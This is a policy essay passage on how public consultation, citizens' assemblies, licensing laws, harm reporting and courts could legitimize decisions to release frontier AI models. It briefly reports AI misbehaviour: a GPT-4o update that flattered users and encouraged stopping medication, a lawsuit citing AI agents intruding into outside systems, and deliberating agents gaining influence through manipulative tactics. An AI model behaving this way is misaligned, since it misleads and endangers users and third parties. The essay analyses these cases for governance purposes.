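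Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods illustrate this objection. Anthropic's experiment kept only statements that both opinion groups supported, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Both choices are sensible for a company that needs a single default, but they left the companies to decide the matters on which people disagreed, where they most needed outside authority.

In addition to consultation, Cohen and Suzor propose making it easier for the public to challenge companies' decisions. People would need to be able to organise, for example by bringing legal claims together. They would also need independent sources of information, such as audits, and a separation of powers so that a company does not judge complaints against itself. Cohen and Suzor admit that public interest groups face high costs and that not every decision should be open to challenge. Such challenges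 could raise questions that the organisers of a consultation did not put on the agenda, although well-funded groups could bring them more easily than scattered victims.

The Odyssean Institute goes further, saying OpenAI's efforts look like market research "masquerading as a public good". That seems too harsh a judgement of motives. A Meta organiser told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to democratic input was "very real". OpenAI published its data and listed the weaknesses of its own study, and Huang and colleagues released their data and code. By the criteria for non-tokenistic participation, these projects do fairly well on openness but badly on independence, because the company that organises the participation also makes the decision, with no equivalent of a review board.

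Deliberation run by a company may also change what people think of its products. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits, and Stanford's use of outside advisers and competing experts reduces the risk of bias. But the research on consulting people about emergency trials suggests that a more favorable view is not always better informed.

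### Why a poll is not consent

Opinion polls avoid some of these problems, because an independent organisation can choose the questions and reach people who would never join a forum. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that, of 2,140 US adults surveyed in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the true share saying "too quickly" is probably between 61% and 67%. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) held that view.

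The finding does not seem to depend on one set of answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly" and only 2% said "too slowly", even though 16% said they were not sure.

The poll cannot show that the public has refused consent to new models, because AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI as a whole, whereas consent applies to a particular act. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still welcome a model that helps doctors, and someone content with the pace may object to a model that makes fraud easier. AP-NORC also gave respondents no information about a specific release and did not tell them that their answers would permit or forbid one.

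A favourable poll could not have supplied consent either, because a majority cannot consent for everyone else. Support also depends heavily on the question asked, as it did in the surveys on emergency trials, so a company that chose its own question could probably get majority support for its next release.

Polls can be used to check claims about what the public wants. If a company justifies a fast release by saying most people would support it, there is now evidence against that claim, at least in the United States. The AP-NORC survey also casts doubt on whether politicians could supply the missing authority. When asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do it well.

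## Which forms of participation could legitimize a release decision?

Anyone who wants the public to help decide whether to release a model has to settle how much of the decision to hand over. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, offer a scale for measuring this. At Level 0, a "unilateral authority", such as a company or some kinds of regulator, decides everything. At Level 5, that authority has given up control even over when and how the public decides. Their examples are about rules on AI persuasion, but the scale also fits release decisions.

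| Level | What the public process does | Applied to a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it | An assembly comments on a launch, and the company interprets the comments |
| 2 | Makes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it by a set procedure | An assembly says no, and the company must use that procedure to overrule it |
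| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | The company cannot overrule the assembly |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | Every new frontier model triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Also controls the rules about when to use such processes | Public bodies decide which models need one |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution experiment at about Level 1. They suggest that a company could make release decisions at Level 2 and set its rules for model behaviour at Level 4. The leading American companies now make release decisions at Level 0, apart from whatever governments persuade them to do.

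A higher level is not always better. The process has to be representative, informed and hard to manipulate before it is safe to give it power, and the company must be able to bind itself to the result. The scale also does not specify who should take part. An assembly made up only of a model's users could reach Level 3 and still vote to put bystanders at risk.

### Public comment with a duty to reply

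A regulator can publish a draft decision, invite anyone to comment, and answer the main objections when it publishes the final version. US agencies make most of their rules this way, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The emergency research exception went through this process, and the FDA added a requirement in response to a comment.

Public comment would suit general rules for AI, such as which tests a model must pass before release. It suits decisions about single models less well, because much of the evidence is confidential and commenters could not examine it. Commenters are also a poor sample of those at risk, since they tend to have time, strong opinions or legal help. AI has also made it easy to produce thousands of comments, so a regulator should consider the arguments and ignore how many comments repeat each one.

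### An assembly that sets limits in advance

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In-person assemblies often have only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). Convening one for every release would be too slow and expensive. But a standing assembly could decide beforehand how much risk bystanders may bear, what evidence a company must produce and when it must pay compensation. Its members would not need confidential information about any particular model.

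*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes the nearest published proposal, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans chosen at random for two-year terms. After three months of training, the members would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would analyse the candidate constitutions. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three selected constitutions to sell it to the federal government, but could otherwise ignore them.

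Frazier's proposal relies on federal contracts because few companies would give them up, and he expects other customers to prefer the same models. But the council would decide how a model behaves, not whether a company may release it. A model that follows an excellent constitution most of the time could still be dangerous when it doesn't. Members would also only choose among texts written by others, and industry experts would help prepare the members' training materials.

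*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) goes further, proposing that the public help draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultation, and that every frontier model in the country be required to use it in training. Companies could not avoid this requirement by forgoing government contracts, but it too covers how models behave rather than whether they are released. For release decisions, the lottery is the more useful part of both proposals.

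A lottery can leave out the people most at risk. In the hypothetical release from earlier, 10,000 bystanders face a serious risk. If they all live in the United States, a random assembly of 150 Americans has less than a 1 in 200 chance of including any of them. The organisers would have to recruit extra members from groups likely to suffer, such as past victims of fraud. They could not do this for harms that nobody expects.

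An assembly's decision also applies to the people who opposed it. Fulay and colleagues tested whether people accept such decisions more readily after hearing from those who disagree with them. In an experiment with 181 online workers, every participant saw policy decisions that went against their own preferences, on issues such as a higher minimum wage. Some explored a display of other participants' views, with recordings of the experiences behind them. This group rated the process as more legitimate and trusted it more, but hearing opposing views did not consistently make people more willing to engage with one another.

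The result is encouraging for assemblies, but it concerns whether people accept a decision, not whether the decision-makers had the right to make it. An organiser could use the same display to make people content with a decision that ignored them.

### Seats for people at risk

A board with power to refuse a release could reserve some seats for groups likely to be harmed, such as fraud victims, workers in jobs exposed to AI, or hospitals that run old software. A small board can meet within days. Its members can also sign confidentiality agreements, which lets them judge evidence too sensitive for a public meeting.

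The power that board seats give affected groups depends on the voting rule. If three of nine members come from affected groups, the other six can always outvote them under simple majority. If a release needs seven votes, those three can block it. A compromise would let any three members force a short delay and a written reply.

It is hard to decide who gets seats on the board. A charity for fraud victims can nominate somebody, but people harmed in an unforeseen way have no organisation yet. A member who cannot discuss confidential evidence with the people she represents has to guess what they would say. After a few years, she may also have more in common with the other members than with those people.

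Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company should have removed particular posts, gives outsiders real but narrow power. Ovadya and colleagues place its rulings on single posts near Level 4 and its broader policy recommendations at Level 1, and they rate it below Level 1 for representation. Frazier complains that it consists of elite lawyers, former policymakers and leaders of large organisations, with no direct connection to users. Meta had earlier let users vote on some policies, but too few voted.

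### Legislation and licensing

A legislature could forbid companies to release frontier models without a licence, as it does for new drugs. Elected representatives would then have authorised whoever decides on each release, and the law would bind every company in the country, including those with no interest in listening to the public.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled such a bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced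 systems would then need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would give an outside body the power to refuse, which no outside body has today. But its advisory board would consist of experts, and the summary doesn't mention consulting the people at risk, who would have influence through elections. The first definition of superintelligence is so broad that companies would probably argue over whether it already covered their products.

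Cappelletti thought the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), Democrats have since won back control, which improves the prospects for some regulation. But President Trump has resisted greater oversight, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a milder law, under which the most capable models would undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the findings and how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

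The duty to publish a response is an improvement on a voluntary, secret review. OpenAI's worry about giving a new institution more power than it has the staff to use is also reasonable. But the document says that no one company should decide the pace of AI, and then leaves each release to the company that built the model. It would also have federal law replace state laws on the same risks, so states could not make up for a weak federal law.

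Any licensing law has to specify how much risk is too much. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill would define. Setting those levels is partly a technical matter, but it also requires a moral judgement about what risks some people may impose on others. Congress could ask an assembly for that judgement before defining the term.

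### Reports of harm, with power to recall

No procedure before a release will catch every problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that these complaints worked because the problem was widespread and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a duller problem that harmed only a small group might not have spread online.

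Dai and colleagues propose a formal system in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. The US vaccine reporting system works this way: if reports of heart inflammation after a vaccine exceed the normal rate, officials investigate. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

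The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or charity. A developer can reverse an update at once but may prefer not to find a problem. A charity has no such conflict, but in Dai and colleagues' example of a bank's lending algorithm, it can only gather evidence for something like a lawsuit. A regulator with the power to restrict a model would be both independent and able to act.

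Whether the system works depends on how many victims report. Suppose the hypothetical release harms ten bystanders, and the regulator investigates after three similar reports. If each victim has a 50% chance of reporting, the regulator will get at least three reports 95% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance, it will get that many 7% of the time. Users can attach a transcript of their conversation, but someone who receives a fraudulent phone call usually cannot tell which model produced it, or whether any did. Reporting therefore serves users better than bystanders unless companies must search their own records when a victim comes forward.

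Reporting gives people no say before they face the risk, so it cannot legitimize the original decision to release. It can justify letting the release continue, because the company's permission then depends on what happens to the people exposed.

### Courts

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), to stop AI from independently conducting or directing research into such systems.

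Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own warnings and on incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems. ABC News reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computers. The plaintiffs say they were harmed by having to divert resources from other work.

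A court has several features that company consultations lack. The plaintiffs choose the question and don't need the company's permission to begin, the defendants have to answer, the judge must give reasons, and an appeal is possible. But the bystanders did not choose the four groups, and a single judge would be deciding for millions of people who are not part of the case, some of whom want the new models.

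Cases about harm that has not happened yet are also hard to win, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urge caution about bringing them. Suits over past harm are more familiar. Florida, for example, has asked a court to declare OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An elected state government is a more representative plaintiff than a charity, but Florida too sued after the release.

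Courts are slow as well. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that after Meta won an antitrust case filed in 2020, many observers concluded that such cases cannot keep up with technology products. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but usually only if the plaintiffs already have strong evidence. Courts are therefore better at enforcing limits set by others than at deciding, model by model, which risks are acceptable.

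### The options compared

The first six rows of the table list the criteria that participation must meet to be more than token. The entries assume that each option is run well.

| | Public comment | Assembly | Seats on a board | Licensing law | Harm reports | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks people early | For rules | Yes | Yes | Through elections | No | Rarely |
| Leaves an important question open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether to continue | Only legal questions |
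| Fair sample of those at risk | No | Partly | Partly | Voters only | No | No |
| Written answer to objections | Yes | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | Usually | If the law requires it | Yes |
| Independent power to stop | No | Only if binding | Yes | Yes | With a regulator | Yes |
| Public record | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | In summary | Mostly |
| Speed | Months | Months, before any release | Days | Years to pass, then weeks | Days to months after harm | Often years |
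| Copes with secret evidence | Badly | Badly, but needs little | Well | Well | Fairly well | Partly |
| Cost | Low | High per meeting | Moderate | High | Moderate | High for plaintiffs |

No option does well on every row, but several make up for one another's faults. An assembly is representative but slow, while a board is quick and can keep secrets. A law can make the decisions of both binding, and harm reports can help correct their mistakes.

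### Thirty days before a release

The American order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other partners get it. A month could be enough for a legitimate decision if the public had already made the choices that take the longest.

Suppose Congress has created a licensing agency, and a standing assembly of 150 people has decided that no bystander may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm from a release during its first year. This limit applies unless Congress votes to change it and gives reasons, which puts it at Level 2. Level 2 seems right because the assembly's members are representative but unelected.

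A company then applies to release the hypothetical model, which would have 100 million users and expose 10,000 bystanders to a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, ten times the limit.

| Days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | The agency and outside evaluators test the model in secret |
| 15–20 | A board of nine, three of them from groups at risk, studies the results and questions the company |
| 21–25 | The company answers objections in writing and proposes changes |
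| 26–29 | The board decides and publishes its reasons |
| 30 | If the board approves, the first users get access |

The published decision would state which limits applied, how close the model came to them, what the main objections were and how the members voted. It would leave out details that could help an attacker. The agency would also send any refusal to regulators abroad.

The board could also approve a limited release. If the risk to bystanders rises in proportion to the number of users, limiting access to 10 million people would cut each bystander's risk to 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit, and the expected number of victims from ten to one. The risk is unlikely to be exactly proportional, because a single criminal can harm many people, so the company should first admit the customers it can check most easily.

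Before admitting more people, the company would have to show that better safeguards had reduced the risk. The agency would have to judge this from more frequent events, such as attempted frauds that the safeguards blocked or missed, because an absence of victims would not show it. With one victim expected, there is a 37% chance of seeing none even if nothing has improved. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 bystanders to go unharmed, and there are only 10,000.

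The stopping rule could require the company to stop admitting new users after three confirmed cases of serious harm, and to suspend the model unless it can quickly show that something else caused the harm. If the original estimate was right and cases are independent, this rule would trigger a needless pause about 8% of the time. If the risk was five times higher than estimated, the rule would detect this 88% of the time. That figure would fall to 46% if half the victims never came forward. The rule would act too late to stop a single fault that harmed everyone at once, so the confidential tests would have to look for such faults beforehand.

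OpenAI would let the company release the model if the testers have not finished after 30 days. That protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it also gives them a reason to hand over evidence slowly. The law could instead allow one 30-day extension, with published reasons, and let the company go to court if the agency still failed to decide. Bystanders would then not bear the risk of an early release merely because the government was short of staff.

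### The case for leaving the public out

In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five reasons for not involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call for wider participation rests on insufficient grounds and does not respond to a real demand for legitimation, and that such participation duplicates existing forms of government. He also argues that it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice, and that it is morally short-sighted, so it creates moral problems of its own.

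Several of these points are persuasive. Taking part requires time, which is hardest for poorer people to give unpaid. A crowd can overlook a small group's interests, and most uses of AI, such as correcting spelling, need no special authorisation. The duplication objection is weaker for frontier releases, because no outside body has to approve them. The case for requiring legitimation is also stronger for these releases, because bystanders cannot refuse the risk.

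Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave everything to companies or add new layers of participation. He could therefore support much of the 30-day procedure, including the agency, the published reasons and the right to go to court, while asking what the assembly adds. The answer depends on whether one trusts elected politicians to set the limits. The distrust of both parties in the AP-NORC survey is a reason to look beyond them, but a body chosen by lot would also have to earn people's trust.

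Others would leave the decision to experts, because few people can judge whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, and a mistake could kill many others. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. But Rose, who worked on Meta's public forums, argues that the public should define values and priorities while experts carry them out.

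This division is sensible, but the two tasks overlap. Experts can estimate that a bystander's risk is 1 in 1,000, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether she should have to bear it. But they also have to choose which harms to test for and how to treat uncertain results, and those choices affect the estimate, as METR's treatment of cheating did. The assembly should therefore set rules for uncertainty as well, such as whether to use the most likely estimate or a more cautious one.

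A third alternative is the market. Customers can abandon a bad product, insurers can charge more for a dangerous one, and a company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. No committee has to predict what people want. The market works well for users and for moderate harms. But bystanders are not customers, and many would never learn which model harmed them. Insurance may also fail for the largest risks. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

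### Delay, rivals and people abroad

In the hypothetical release, users gain $2 billion. If they gain it evenly over a year, a 30-day delay costs them about $164 million, more than 30 times the bystanders' total expected loss of $5 million. Limiting access to 10 million users for the whole year would reduce users' gain by $1.8 billion and prevent about nine injuries.

People who decide by adding up gains and losses would reject the procedure for this model, and their objection has some merit. An assembly that saw these figures might drop the cap for harms that money can repair and require full compensation instead. Caps make more sense for deaths and catastrophic risks, where compensation is impossible and a month's delay is a small loss by comparison. The agency can also reduce the delay by testing while the company does its own final checks.

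A company that voluntarily waited a month might lose customers to rivals that did not. A law solves this problem within one country by making every company wait, but it binds foreign developers only if they want to sell there. Sanders and Casar would use international agreements and export controls to extend their ban. The political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests barring countries and companies that refuse to take part from joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips. None of this would stop a determined rival, and a country that feared falling behind in military technology would find it hard to wait.

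Including people abroad raises a problem of fairness as well as enforcement. If the assembly's 150 seats were divided in proportion to the world's population, Americans would get about six, and Congress would be very unlikely to let such a body set American limits. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a separate global process in three stages. First, AI systems would consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, perhaps convened by the United Nations.

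The result would have moral weight but no legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since it would depend on a few companies' models and users. She cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Still, her process could produce limits that national assemblies would have to consider. A national board could also reserve a seat for people abroad, though one person can hardly represent most of humanity.

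Models with downloadable weights do not fit the 30-day procedure, because neither staged access nor a stopping rule works once anyone can copy the model. The board would have to judge such a release as if everyone had access on the first day and somebody had removed the safeguards. Many smaller models could still pass. Defenders of open models can reply that these models reduce the dominance of a few large companies, which is a gain for anyone worried about unaccountable power. The assembly should weigh that benefit against the fact that a dangerous model cannot be recalled once its weights are released.

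Finally, companies may capture the bodies that are supposed to restrain them. A company would find it hard to lobby an assembly in advance, because nobody knows who will be in it, but it can influence the experts who brief the assembly's members. Board members serve longer and are easier to influence. Short terms, published conflicts of interest and briefings from opposing experts would help. Letting outsiders challenge a decision in court would also help, because a company would then have to influence the judge as well.

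### AI agents as stand-ins for the public

Assemblies are slow and cannot easily see secret evidence. An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that AI might help with both problems. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind had an AI agent interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers suggest that such agents could discuss information that companies and governments cannot share with the public.

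In the main study, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents themselves, sending an agent instead, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Sending an agent closed about half of the gap between the single AI and taking part themselves, and 68% of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire.

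The agents' influence is more worrying. In 5,947 further discussions among agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's budget came to what each person wanted. If a person would give priority *i* a share *pᵢ* and the group gave it *gᵢ*, both in percent, the similarity is

100 − ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *gᵢ*|

Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and got 25 for each, would score 80. People scored higher if they told their agents to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. In a real decision, people who knew these tricks would have more say. Eighty percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

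Dividing a budget is also much easier than deciding whether to allow a model to endanger strangers. When the team let agents write policies in ordinary language, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people disagree about AI far more, so quick agreement among agents is a reason for suspicion.

Agents could still be useful during the 30 days. The agency might let several hundred of them, each briefed by a different member of the public, read the confidential test results and look for objections the board had missed. The board can judge these objections on their merits, but it should not count the agents' approval as the public's. That approval would be a form of hypothetical consent, and the people who briefed the agents could not see the evidence to check whether their agents had judged it as they would.
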